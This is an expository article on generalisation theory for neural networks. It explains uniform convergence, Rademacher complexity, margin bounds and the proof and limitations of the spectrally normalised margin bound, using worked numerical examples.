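# Normalised margin bounds for neural networks and the limits of uniform convergence

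## Generalisation error, uniform convergence and margins

A generalisation bound is a proven limit on how much worse a learned classifier can do on new data than on its training data. Older bounds for neural networks depended on the number of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so they give no guarantee for modern networks, which often have far more weights than training examples. Normalised margin bounds instead depend on the size of the weights relative to how decisively the network gets its training examples right. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved one of the most influential bounds of this type in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that the problem goes beyond the choice of quantity. The bounds they examined all rely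 on a proof technique called uniform convergence, and they constructed learning problems in which that technique cannot explain a network's success.

Both papers concern the generalisation gap, which is a classifier's test error minus its training error. Many papers call this gap the generalisation error. A learner receives n training examples drawn independently from some probability distribution, each an input x with its correct label y, and returns a classifier f. The training error of f is the fraction of the training examples that it gets wrong. Its test error is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same distribution wrong, which researchers estimate on held-out examples. The classifiers that a learner could return make up its hypothesis class, H. For a neural network, H contains every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights.

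### Why a bound covers a whole class

Suppose someone fixes a classifier f before looking at any data. Each training example is then an independent trial that f fails with probability equal to its test error, and the training error is just the average of n such trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent variables, makes the probability that the test error exceeds the training error by more than t at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

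test error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01 the last term is 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for a fixed classifier, so it cannot be applied directly to one that training has chosen using the sample. For example, a learner that stores its training set and answers "cat" to everything else has zero training error on every sample (barring contradictory labels), whatever its test error. Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), explains the problem. For each fixed f, the inequality guarantees that the samples on which f looks much better than it is are rare, but those samples can differ from one f to the next. A learner that sees the sample first may therefore always pick a classifier for which that sample is one of the rare misleading ones.

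The usual fix is to require a single small set of misleading samples for all classifiers. This property is uniform convergence: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the training and test errors differ by at most ε for every f in H simultaneously. The bound then covers whichever classifier in H the learner returns. This definition is two-sided because it limits the difference in both directions. A guarantee needs only the one-sided version, which limits how far the test error can exceed the training error. However, nearly all existing techniques deliver the two-sided version, and Nagarajan and Kolter's impossibility proof concerns that version.

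A finite class shows what the repair costs. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). If H has |H| members, the chance that any of them has a gap above t is therefore at most |H| exp(−2nt²), and solving again for t gives

gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ) for every f in H.

If we choose a classifier after seeing the data, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers we could have chosen. The increase can be small. With n = 50,000, δ = 0.01 and a million classifiers to choose from, ln|H| is 13.8 and the bound is 0.014, only twice the bound for a single fixed classifier.

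A neural network with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can compute at most 2 to the power 52.8 million different functions, so ln|H| can be as large as 36.6 million. With 50,000 training examples, the formula then bounds the gap by 19, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. To bring the bound below 1, the class would have to be small enough to identify any function in it with about 144,000 bits, or fewer than three bits per training example.

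### Networks that fit any labels

Counting functions is crude because many settings of the weights give the same answers on the data, so the classical refinement counts labellings instead. With two classes there are 2ⁿ ways to label n points, and the VC dimension of H (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, give the resulting bound on the gap as a constant times √(VC dimension / n). Baum and Haussler, in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, used the VC dimension to derive a number of examples sufficient for a network of threshold units to generalise, and that number grows at least as fast as the number of weights. Bartlett (1993), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks*,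 showed that the VC dimension of two-layer threshold networks is itself at least linear in the number of weights. This theory therefore gives no reason to expect a network with thirty times as many weights as examples to generalise.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the mismatch experimentally in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained ordinary image-recognition networks on the random labels, keeping the networks and training settings the same as for the true labels. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps based on a few examples at a time. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation, meaning methods such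 as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that are intended to prevent overfitting. On the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
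| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

After training on random labels, test accuracy is necessarily that of guessing among ten categories. Surprisingly, the networks fitted the random labels (fourth column), and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning. The networks also fitted the training data when random noise replaced the images. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the corrupted fraction until it reached 90%.

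They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on any n distinct inputs of dimension d. The network uses ReLU units, which leave a positive signal unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The construction projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, and places the threshold of one unit just before each point. Each unit affects only the points beyond its threshold, so one can choose the output weights one at a time along the line. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images this takes about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the networks in the table.

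A VC bound holds for every data distribution and depends only on H and n, so it takes the same value whatever the distribution. Images with random labels also come from a distribution, and on it the small Inception network has a gap of about 0.9. The bound must therefore be at least about 0.9 for the true labels too, where the measured gap was 0.14. For this reason, Bartlett and colleagues call any analysis that rests only on the number of possible labellings "doomed".

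The random-label experiment is evidence against rescuing the classical account by assuming that training never uses most of H, which would make the effective class much simpler than the architecture suggests. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a simple effective class would imply a small gap on random labels too. Since test error there is unavoidably high, training error would also have to be high, but it was nearly zero. Explicit regularisation does not solve the problem, because the small Inception network still fitted random labels with weight decay on, though AlexNet with weight decay did not. The restriction could still depend on the data, since SGD may end up in a simple part of H when the labels have a pattern and in a complicated part when they do not. A bound that exploits this needs a complexity measure that differs between the networks trained on patterned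 and random labels, even though their architecture and number of weights are identical.

### Margins in place of parameter counts

The first ingredient is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. Take the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and flip a fair coin for each to get signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of a class F is the average, over the coin flips, of

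the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) over all f in F.

A class with a single function has Rademacher complexity zero, because the random signs cancel on average. A class of ±1-valued functions that can produce every sign pattern has complexity 1. For ±1-valued classes, the gap is at most the Rademacher complexity (averaged over samples) plus the Hoeffding term √(ln(1/δ)/2n), again for every f in the class at once. Rademacher complexity measures nearly the same thing as the random-label experiment, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that for the full class of a network that fits random labels, the complexity is about 1 and the bound is useless.

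Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity also applies to functions with real-valued outputs, and it depends on the size of those outputs. Multiplying every function in F by 3 triples the complexity, so restricting the weights to be small lowers it. But the scale of f doesn't affect which class it predicts. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the prediction is the sign of f(x), which stays the same when f is multiplied by 1/1000.

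What gives size a meaning is the margin. With two classes, the margin of f on an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the answer is right and large when the output is far from the point of changing sides. With more classes it is the output for the correct class minus the largest output for any other class. The ramp loss turns margins into a penalty. Fix a threshold γ > 0. The loss is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, 0 if the margin is at least γ, and falls in a straight line in between. It is never smaller than the plain error count, so a limit on the ramp loss of a classifier on new data also limits its test error. And because its slope is at most 1/γ, passing the outputs of a class through it multiplies the Rademacher complexity R by at most 1/γ. Together these facts give a margin bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

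test error ≤ average ramp loss on the training set + 2R/γ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The bound is one-sided, but it is still an instance of uniform convergence because it holds simultaneously for every function in F, with the ramp loss in place of the error count. Increasing γ shrinks the second term but can increase the first, since more training examples may then fall short of the threshold.

Linear classifiers show the gain most cleanly. Let f(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most A and every input has length at most B. For given signs, the best choice of w points along the sum Σ σᵢxᵢ, so the quantity to average is (A/n) times the length of that sum. The squared length of the sum averages out to the sum of the squared lengths ‖xᵢ‖², because the signs are independent and the cross terms cancel. That is at most nB². Hence R is at most AB/√n, by an argument that takes Bartlett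 and Mendelson half a page, and the margin bound becomes

test error ≤ average ramp loss on the training set + 2AB/(γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The bound does not depend on the number of weights. If every training example has margin at least γ and AB/γ = 10, then with 50,000 examples the bound on test error is just under 0.1, whether the inputs have a hundred coordinates or a million. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, later sharpened and extended results of this kind. The ratio γ/(AB) is a normalised margin. Doubling w doubles both the margins and the length of w, so the ratio does not change.

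A linear classifier with enough coordinates can fit any labels, but it fits random labels only with a small margin. The calculation above implies that, averaged over random labellings, the largest margin that a weight vector of length A can achieve on all n examples is at most AB/√n. For 50,000 examples, a classifier that fits random labels therefore typically needs AB/γ of about 224 or more, while the bound drops below 1 only when AB/γ is under about 112. Real labels may allow a much larger margin, and then the bound is small for real labels and vacuous for random ones. A bound that used the parameter count instead of length and margin would be the same for both.

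Wide margins also help generalisation for a geometrical reason. When the margin is wide, small changes to w do not change the predictions on the training set, so a rough description of w is enough to reproduce them. The infinite class then behaves like a finite one with modest ln|H|.

The weight norm alone is a poor guide to generalisation, however. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits exactly, using a linear model on transformed inputs with the shortest possible weight vector. The vector's length was about 220, and the model's test error was 1.2%. When they first preprocessed the images with wavelets, the length rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. They took this as evidence that a small norm explains only a small part of generalisation. The comparison doesn't quite test the bound, because preprocessing also changes the inputs, and the bound depends on weight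 length times input length divided by margin.

These ideas predate the puzzle they are now used to address. Vapnik had used the size of a linear classifier's outputs to sharpen error estimates. This work led to support vector machines, which look for the separating plane with the widest margin. Bartlett extended the idea to neural networks in 1996, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*. He considered networks of L layers of sigmoid units, whose outputs stay within a fixed range, and assumed that the absolute values of the weights entering each unit sum to at most A. For input dimension d, his bound on the gap is of order (cA)^(L(L+1)/2) · √(ln d / n), where c is a constant and logarithmic factors are left out. The training error here also includes examples that the network classifies correctly but by too small a margin.

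The bound does not depend on the number of units, so a layer can be any width. But the exponent grows with depth. With five layers it is 15, so even cA = 2 gives a factor of 32,768. The full journal version is Bartlett (1998), *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*. Zhang and colleagues point out that its main result does not cover ReLU networks, whose outputs have no upper limit. The 2017 bound does cover them, using a measure of the weights called spectral complexity.

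Boosting was a striking early success for the margin idea. Boosting algorithms train many simple classifiers in sequence, each focused on the examples that earlier ones tended to misclassify, and combine them by a weighted vote. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) applied boosting to decision trees on a dataset of letters. Training error reached zero after five trees, when test error was 8.4%. Test error then fell to 3.1% after a thousand trees, although the combined classifier had grown to more than two million nodes and an account based on size would predict a rise.

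They explained this by showing that the margins were still growing. A voting classifier is already normalised, since its votes sum to one and its margin (votes for the correct label minus votes for the leading wrong one) lies between −1 and 1. After five trees, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after a hundred trees none did. They proved a bound that depends on the fraction of examples with small margins, on n and on the complexity of a single tree, but not on the number of trees. They said the bound was too loose for numerical predictions, but it offered an explanation for the shape of the curve.

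### What a bound must do to explain

Testing a trained network on 10,000 fresh images gives its test error to within about 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid here because the network was trained without those images. Nagarajan points out in his thesis that this does not explain why the network generalises, since it amounts to observing that the network does well on unseen data because it does well on unseen data. He proposes that an explanation of a learner's success should use only the information the learner had, which means the training set and the course of training. He questions this rule near the end of the thesis, but the bounds discussed here all follow it.

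Nagarajan and Kolter set out five things that such a bound should do:

- It should be small, ideally below 1.
- It should vary with width and depth as the measured gap does. Wider networks often generalise better in practice, so the bound should not grow with width.
- It should hold for the network that SGD actually produces, with no compression, added randomness or special regularisation.
- It should increase with the proportion of randomly flipped training labels.
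- It should decrease with n at the same rate as the measured gap.

They wrote in 2019 that no known bound met even the first four criteria together. They added the fifth themselves, and it had received little attention, perhaps because the older bounds meet it easily. A standard bound from the VC dimension of ReLU networks is of order Lh/√n for depth L and width h. It falls with n at a reasonable rate, but for a network of five layers and width 1,024 trained on 60,000 examples it is about 21, before any constants.

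How much each requirement should count is partly a matter of judgement, as Nagarajan acknowledges in the thesis. He is fairly relaxed about the first, arguing that proofs use loose constants and that a very large bound may still rise and fall with the true gap. He is much stricter about the last, because a bound that gets the effect of more data wrong seems to him more fundamentally flawed than one that misses small variations due to other training settings.

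## The spectrally normalised margin bound and its proof

For a linear classifier, the length of the weight vector limits how far the output can move when the input moves. A deep network has a weight matrix for each layer, so Bartlett and colleagues replace the length with a combination of the norms of these matrices. Their network has L layers. It multiplies the input x by a matrix A₁, applies a fixed nonlinearity such as ReLU, multiplies the result by A₂, and so on. The predicted class is the one with the largest output.

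The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. So if the layers have spectral norms s₁, …, s_L, moving the input by a distance t moves the output by at most t · s₁ ⋯ s_L. The product s₁ ⋯ s_L is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest factor for which such a guarantee holds.

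### The theorem

Theorem 1.1 of the 2017 paper holds for any distribution of examples. Fix the architecture, meaning the sizes of the layers and the nonlinearities. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every setting of the weights and every γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ R ln W / (γn) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) ).

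The symbol Õ hides a numerical constant and some further logarithmic factors. The other ingredients are these:

- The fraction with margin at most γ counts outright mistakes and also correct answers that win by γ or less. It is never smaller than the average ramp loss.
- The data norm ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the n training inputs. When every input has length B it equals B√n, and the main term becomes BR ln W/(γ√n). This has the same shape as the linear bound, with R in place of the weight length.
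- W is the largest dimension of any weight matrix, counting the input and output sizes. Only its logarithm appears, so going from 1,000 units per layer to 10,000 adds 2.3 to a factor of about 7.
- R is the spectral complexity of the network. (Rademacher complexity, which had this letter in the linear case, appears by name from here on.)

The formula for the spectral complexity is

R = (∏ sᵢ) × ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

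with the product and the sum running over the L layers. The number bᵢ is the (2,1) norm of Aᵢ − Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is a reference matrix that someone chooses before seeing the data. To compute bᵢ, take the weights entering one unit of the layer, subtract the corresponding entries of Mᵢ, find the Euclidean length of what remains, and add up these lengths over all the units. The first factor of R is the product of spectral norms and the second is the correction factor.

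A nonlinearity that can stretch distances by up to a factor of ρ multiplies the product of spectral norms by ρ. ReLU has ρ = 1, and so does max-pooling, which keeps the largest signal in each group of neighbouring units, provided the groups do not overlap. If each signal belongs to at most nine groups, ρ is at most 3. The bound also assumes that the nonlinearities map zero to zero, which ReLU does and the standard sigmoid does not, and that the layers have no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input).

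The inequality holds for every γ at once, so we can choose γ after training, whereas the linear bound needed a γ fixed in advance. Like the linear bound, the inequality is a case of one-sided uniform convergence.

The bound uses reference matrices because the (2,1) norm is large even for some very simple layers. A layer that copies 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has the identity as its matrix. The identity's spectral norm is 1, but its (2,1) norm is 1,000 because each of its 1,000 rows has length 1. In a residual network (ResNet), each layer computes a small adjustment to a copy of its input, and Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity as the reference there. A layer close to copying then has a small b. For AlexNet they take M = 0. The random initial weights would also qualify as references, since they do not depend on the data. But subtracting a reference reduces only the correction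 factor, and the product still contains the full spectral norm of every layer.

Bartlett and colleagues describe their bound as free of the numbers of layers and units outside logarithms. The formula does not contain either number explicitly outside logarithms, but its correction factor grows with both in practice. With M = 0, each ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is at least 1, because the summed row lengths of a matrix are at least its spectral norm. The correction factor is therefore at least L^(3/2), as Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) point out in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. Even if the product of spectral norms stays constant, the bound becomes trivial once L reaches the order of n^(1/3), which is about 37 layers for 50,000 examples. Each ratio can be as large as the width W, as the copying layer shows, so the correction factor lies between L^(3/2) and W·L^(3/2).

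Bartlett and colleagues told their reviewers that they wanted to compare architectures "with drastically different numbers of layers". The correction factor matters for such comparisons because its smallest possible value rises from 11 for a 5-layer network to 354 for a 50-layer one.

### Why a raw margin means nothing

Doubling the weights of one layer of a ReLU network doubles every output, because ReLU(2x) = 2 ReLU(x). Every margin therefore doubles and no prediction changes. When M = 0, the layer's spectral norm and (2,1) norm both double, so their ratio stays the same and R doubles only through the product of spectral norms. If γ also doubles, the same training examples have margins below it, and both R/γ and the bound are unchanged.

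Without R in the numerator, the bound would be false, because the same rescaling could make it arbitrarily small. Nagarajan considers a hypothetical bound proportional to 1/γ, multiplied only by quantities such as depth, width and input length. Suppose a network fits its training set with every margin at least γ. Multiplying its last layer by 1,000 leaves its classifications unchanged but makes every margin 1,000 times larger, so the hypothetical bound becomes 1,000 times smaller. Larger factors bring the bound as close to zero as desired. It would then guarantee near-perfect generalisation even for a network that has fitted random labels, whose test error on CIFAR-10 is about 90%.

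Dividing the margin by the Euclidean norm of all the weights taken together would not fix the problem. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* leaves it to readers to work out why this norm, which works well for linear models, fails for multi-layer ReLU networks. One reason is that rescaling the weights can still change the normalised margin without changing the classifier. Doubling every weight in a three-layer network doubles the norm and multiplies the margins by eight, so their ratio rises fourfold. Multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten leaves the function unchanged but generally changes the norm. Dividing by the product of spectral norms instead gives the same normalised margin before and after either rescaling.

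If the reference matrix is not zero, the invariance is only partial, because rescaling a layer changes its distance from its reference. For M = 0 the invariance is exact up to logarithms, and the natural normalised margin for deep networks is the margin divided by R‖X‖/n. Bartlett and colleagues plot the distribution of this quantity over the training set in their AlexNet experiments, where it separates true labels from random ones, unlike the raw margin.

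The margin here is a difference between outputs, but in a passage on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool the network), Bartlett and colleagues describe it as the distance an input must travel before its label flips. They report that random noise flipped the labels of 5.86% of the 100 lowest-margin CIFAR-10 images and 0.04% of high-margin ones. A reviewer objected that distance in input space is a different quantity, which the paper had not related to the output margin. The proof does relate the two in one direction. Moving the input by t changes the margin by at most 2t times the product of spectral norms, so an input with margin 10, in a network where that product is 8, must travel at least 10/16 = 0.625 before its label can change. The theorem does not rule out an input with a tiny output margin being far from the boundary.

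### A three-layer example

Suppose a network has three layers, each with spectral norm 2 and (2,1) norm 20, and take M = 0. The product of spectral norms is 8. Each ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is 10, so the correction factor is (3 × 10^(2/3))^(3/2) = 10 × 3^(3/2), or about 52, and R is about 416. Let every input have length 10, let n = 50,000, and suppose that all training margins exceed γ = 10. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the main term is

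10 × 416 / (10 × √50,000) ≈ 1.86.

The bound is vacuous. It scales as 1/√n, so bringing it to 0.1 would take about 17 million examples. Setting γ to 20 would halve it to 0.93, but every training example with margin 20 or less would then count as an error.

The result is very sensitive to depth and to the spectral norms. Adding a fourth layer like the others raises the product to 16, the correction factor to 80 and the main term to 5.7, three times its previous value. Halving all the weights of the original network while keeping γ at 10 lowers the product from 8 to 1 and leaves the correction factor at 52, so the main term falls to 0.23. A network could not get this improvement just by shrinking its weights, because its margins would also fall by a factor of eight. Vacuous values are typical of trained networks too. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous,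 and says that many cannot be evaluated because they contain unknown universal constants. The second criticism does not apply to the 2017 theorem, because its appendix gives the constants.

### From margins to covers

The proof starts from the same margin bound as the linear case, which Lemma 3.1 restates for any number of classes. In the lemma, the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses replaces the earlier R/γ, and the last term is about three times as large. The rest of the proof shows that the ramp losses of networks with limited norms cannot match random signs well on the training inputs.

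One can explicitly find the best match to given signs in a linear class but not in a class of deep networks, so Bartlett and colleagues reduce the infinite class to a finite one. Each network in the class maps the n training inputs to a table of outputs. A cover at scale ε is a finite list of tables such that every network's table lies within distance ε of one on the list, where distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. The logarithm of the length of the shortest such list then replaces the ln|H| used for finite classes.

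Working with whole tables of outputs also removes the number of classes from the bound, except inside ln W. Earlier multi-class proofs handled the outputs one class at a time, and their bounds carried a factor of the square root of the number of classes, about 32 for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The ramp loss of a margin changes by at most 2/γ per unit change in the output vector, regardless of the vector's length. A cover of the outputs at scale ε is therefore a cover of the losses at scale 2ε/γ, which is how 1/γ enters the theorem.

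### Covering one layer

Lemma 3.2 covers the outputs of one layer using Maurey sparsification, which approximates a weighted average of many vectors by a plain average of a few. The more obvious method, a grid on every weight, would lead back to parameter counting because the logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to the number of weights.

Take a layer with d inputs and h units, and let b be the limit on the (2,1) norm of its weight matrix. Define a block as the table of outputs in which one unit copies one input coordinate, with a plus or minus sign, and all the other units output zero. Scale each of the 2dh blocks to size b‖X‖. Multiplying inputs by weights adds up scaled copies of coordinates, so the layer's output is a sum of blocks with nonnegative coefficients. These coefficients total at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the coefficients for each unit total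 at most the length of its incoming weight vector divided by b, and adding over units gives the (2,1) norm divided by b. If the total is below 1, pairs of opposite blocks that cancel can make up the difference.

Now draw k blocks at random, each with probability equal to its weight, and take their plain average. On average the result equals the layer's true output, and the expected squared error is at most b²‖X‖²/k. At least one draw must do as well as the expectation. So every output table lies within b‖X‖/√k of some plain average of k blocks, and there are at most (2dh)^k such averages. Choosing k to make the error equal to ε gives

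ln(size of cover) ≤ ⌈ b²‖X‖²/ε² ⌉ × ln(2dh),

where the half-brackets mean rounding up.

In the first layer of the example, b is 20 and ‖X‖ is 10√50,000. The layer's output for each input has length at most 20. To approximate these outputs with a root-mean-square error of 10 per example, 400 blocks are enough, whatever n is. If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and so a million weights, the logarithm of the cover size is 400 × 14.5, or about 5,800. Halving the error quadruples the number of blocks.

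Bartlett and colleagues state the lemma with the (2,1) norm. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, is never larger, but they note that using it would introduce an extra factor of the dimension even when the data matrix is the identity. Their preprint used the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is never smaller than the (2,1) norm and can exceed it by a factor of √d.

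### Carrying the cover through the layers

Theorem 3.3 extends the cover from one layer to the whole network by induction. The proof starts with a cover of the first layer's outputs. It applies the nonlinearity to each table in that cover, treats the result as the data for the second layer, and covers that layer's outputs. It repeats this step up to the last layer. Each table in one layer's cover needs its own cover at the next layer, so the cover sizes multiply and their logarithms add.

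Two things happen to norms along the way. The data reaching layer i are larger than the original inputs by up to the product of the spectral norms of the layers below, and the size of the cover for layer i depends on that. An error of εᵢ made at layer i also grows on its way to the output, by up to the product of the spectral norms of the layers above. Both effects push in the same direction. If layer i is to contribute no more than a share αᵢ of a total output error ε, the logarithm of its cover (leaving out the factor ln(2W²)) comes to

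‖X‖² (∏ sⱼ)² (bᵢ/sᵢ)² / (αᵢ² ε²).

The layers below and above layer i contribute every spectral norm except that of layer i, so the formula has the full product divided by sᵢ. The product of spectral norms in R therefore comes from carrying data and errors through the other layers, and the bᵢ come from covering each layer by sparsification.

The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 come from how the proof divides the error among the layers. The shares αᵢ must sum to 1, and the best choice makes αᵢ proportional to (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3), which gives layers with large ratios a larger share of the error. The sum over layers of (bᵢ/sᵢ)²/αᵢ² then equals the cube of Σ(bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3), and the next step takes its square root. Equal shares would give L√(Σ(bᵢ/sᵢ)²), and a sum of this form appears in a later PAC-Bayes version of the bound. For three layers with ratios 1, 1 and 100, equal shares give a correction factor of 300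 and the best shares give 114. In the example, where all three ratios are 10, both choices give the same factor.

Most of the slack in the theorem comes from the error analysis, which assumes that each layer's error points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the same for every layer after that. It also assumes the worst case for the size of the data. In his *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, Telgarsky says that one source of looseness is that the induction does not coordinate the behaviour of the layers. He calls the bound loose in practice and writes that it "still leaves a lot to be desired". He also notes that if the proof used only the network's Lipschitz constant, the logarithm of the cover size would grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, whereas the layer-by-layer argument makes the growth polynomial.

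### From covers to the bound

It remains to turn cover sizes into Rademacher complexity. The crude way is to choose one scale, replace every function by its nearest neighbour in the cover, and add the approximation error. With covers whose logarithm grows as 1/ε², the best single scale gives a bound that falls only as n^(−1/4). Dudley's entropy integral does better by using all scales together. Approximate each function coarsely, then correct the approximation with a finer cover, then correct that, and so on. Coarse corrections are large but there are few to choose from, and fine corrections are small but numerous. The resulting bound is

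Rademacher complexity ≤ 4α/√n + (12/n) × ∫ √(ln(size of cover at scale ε)) dε,

with the integral running from α to √n, for any α > 0. Here the square root in the integral is proportional to 1/ε. Each time the scale halves, then, the corrections become half as large and the square root doubles, so every scale contributes equally. There are about ln n scales, and the bound falls as (ln n)/√n.

Bartlett and colleagues set α = 1/n and obtain, for networks with norms below limits fixed in advance, a main term of

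72 × ln(2W) × ln n × ‖X‖R/(γn).

For the three-layer example with W = 1,000, including the omitted factors multiplies the earlier 1.86 by about 5,900, which raises the bound to about 11,000. Part of this increase comes from loose handling of logarithms. The derivation gives √ln(2W²) where the lemma has ln(2W), and keeping the square root would reduce the bound to about 5,500. The bound is of interest because of how it varies with the network's norms and margins, and nobody expected its numerical value to be useful as a guarantee.

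The fixed-limit result needs limits chosen before training, when the norms of the trained network are still unknown. The proof therefore divides all combinations of margin, data norm and layer norms into a grid of cells, and applies the fixed-limit result in each cell with its own small failure probability. These probabilities shrink along the grid so that they sum to δ, so by the union bound the result holds in all the cells at once with probability at least 1 − δ. A trained network gets the bound of the smallest cell that contains it. Rounding up to the edge of a cell doubles the constant from 72 to 144 and adds 1/L to each layer's norm, and the grid adds logarithms of the norms. Because of these added terms, the fully explicit bound is only approximately unchanged by rescaling.

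### Which parts of the complexity term are necessary

An upper bound can be large because the networks really are that complex or because the proof is wasteful. Theorem 3.4 addresses this from below. Consider ReLU networks with a single output and at least two units in every hidden layer, and let the product of their spectral norms be at most r. The theorem says that the Rademacher complexity of this class on any training inputs is at least c‖X‖r/n for some constant c. (The printed statement omits the division by n that the paper's definition of Rademacher complexity includes.)

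The proof represents a linear function as a ReLU network. To compute a·x, let the first layer have two active units, one computing a·x and the other −a·x. ReLU keeps whichever is positive and sets the other to zero. The middle layers copy the two signals, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first to give a·x. If a has length r, the first layer has spectral norm √2·r, the last has √2 and the others have 1, so the product is 2r. The class therefore contains every linear function a·x where the length of a is at most half the class's limit on this product, so it is at least as complex as the set of those functions.

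So if one controls the spectral norms, a dependence on their product is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues add that the norm of the product cannot replace the product of the norms. For example, a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU units that receive x and −x, and an output that adds the two computes |x|, but the product of its weight matrices is zero.

The theorem does not address the correction factor. In the three-layer example, the product of spectral norms alone would give 0.036, again without constants and logarithms, and the correction factor multiplies this by 52, to 1.86. Whether the bound is vacuous in this example therefore depends on whether the correction factor is necessary.

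Part of the correction factor does not reflect the network's complexity, at least for some networks. Golowich and colleagues consider ReLU networks that are one unit wide after the first layer. At any depth, such a network computes a linear function followed by ReLU, so it has the same complexity as a linear classifier. Yet each layer has a ratio bᵢ/sᵢ of 1, so the correction factor is L^(3/2), or 125 for 25 layers.

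Wider networks need some correction. Golowich and colleagues also proved that when only spectral norms are controlled, the Rademacher complexity can be larger than the bound in Theorem 3.4 by a factor of the square root of the width. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) has a similar improvement by the same factor. Its lower bound does not hold for networks without ReLU, so the extra complexity comes from the nonlinearity. *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018) extended Theorem 3.4 to general activation functions and to several classes.

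These results still concern the Rademacher complexity of the raw outputs, which does not exactly determine the number of examples that learning requires, because it grows with the range of the outputs while the ramp loss never exceeds 1. For linear functions in d dimensions, the Rademacher complexity increases without limit as the allowed weight length grows, but the number of points they can label in every possible way with a given margin never exceeds roughly d. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, closed this gap for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They showed that if the inputs have enough dimensions, ReLU networks with limited spectral norms can label a number of points proportional to the width in every possible way with a fixed margin. Any guarantee based on spectral norms alone must therefore depend on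 the width.

Their explanation starts with a square matrix of size h whose entries are +1/√h or −1/√h at random. Its spectral norm stays below a constant however large h is, because the signs cancel. If every entry is replaced by its absolute value, nothing cancels and the spectral norm becomes √h. A nonlinearity with a kink at zero can have this effect on the signals inside a network. But Vardi and colleagues found that the spectral norm is sufficient when the activation function is smooth enough, and for some convolutional networks.

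They also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, limiting the Frobenius norm of that layer gives a guarantee that does not depend on the width. The Frobenius norm of a matrix with h rows can be smaller than its (2,1) norm by a factor of √h, which is about 32 for 1,000 units. So the 2017 correction factor reflects a real effect but can overstate it considerably. These lower bounds describe the worst networks that the norm limits allow, and trained networks may be very different.

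### What the 2017 paper left open

Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem only partly explains generalisation. It shows that a network with large margins relative to its norms will generalise, but not why SGD should find such a network. They suggest that SGD may return networks that are well behaved in other ways too, which a sharper bound could exploit. Without an explanation of why SGD finds such networks, one has to train the network and measure its norms before applying the theorem. It is also unclear why weight decay barely changed the margins in their experiments. Research on boosting has produced regularisers that increase margins directly, and Bartlett and colleagues ask whether something similar could work for neural networks.

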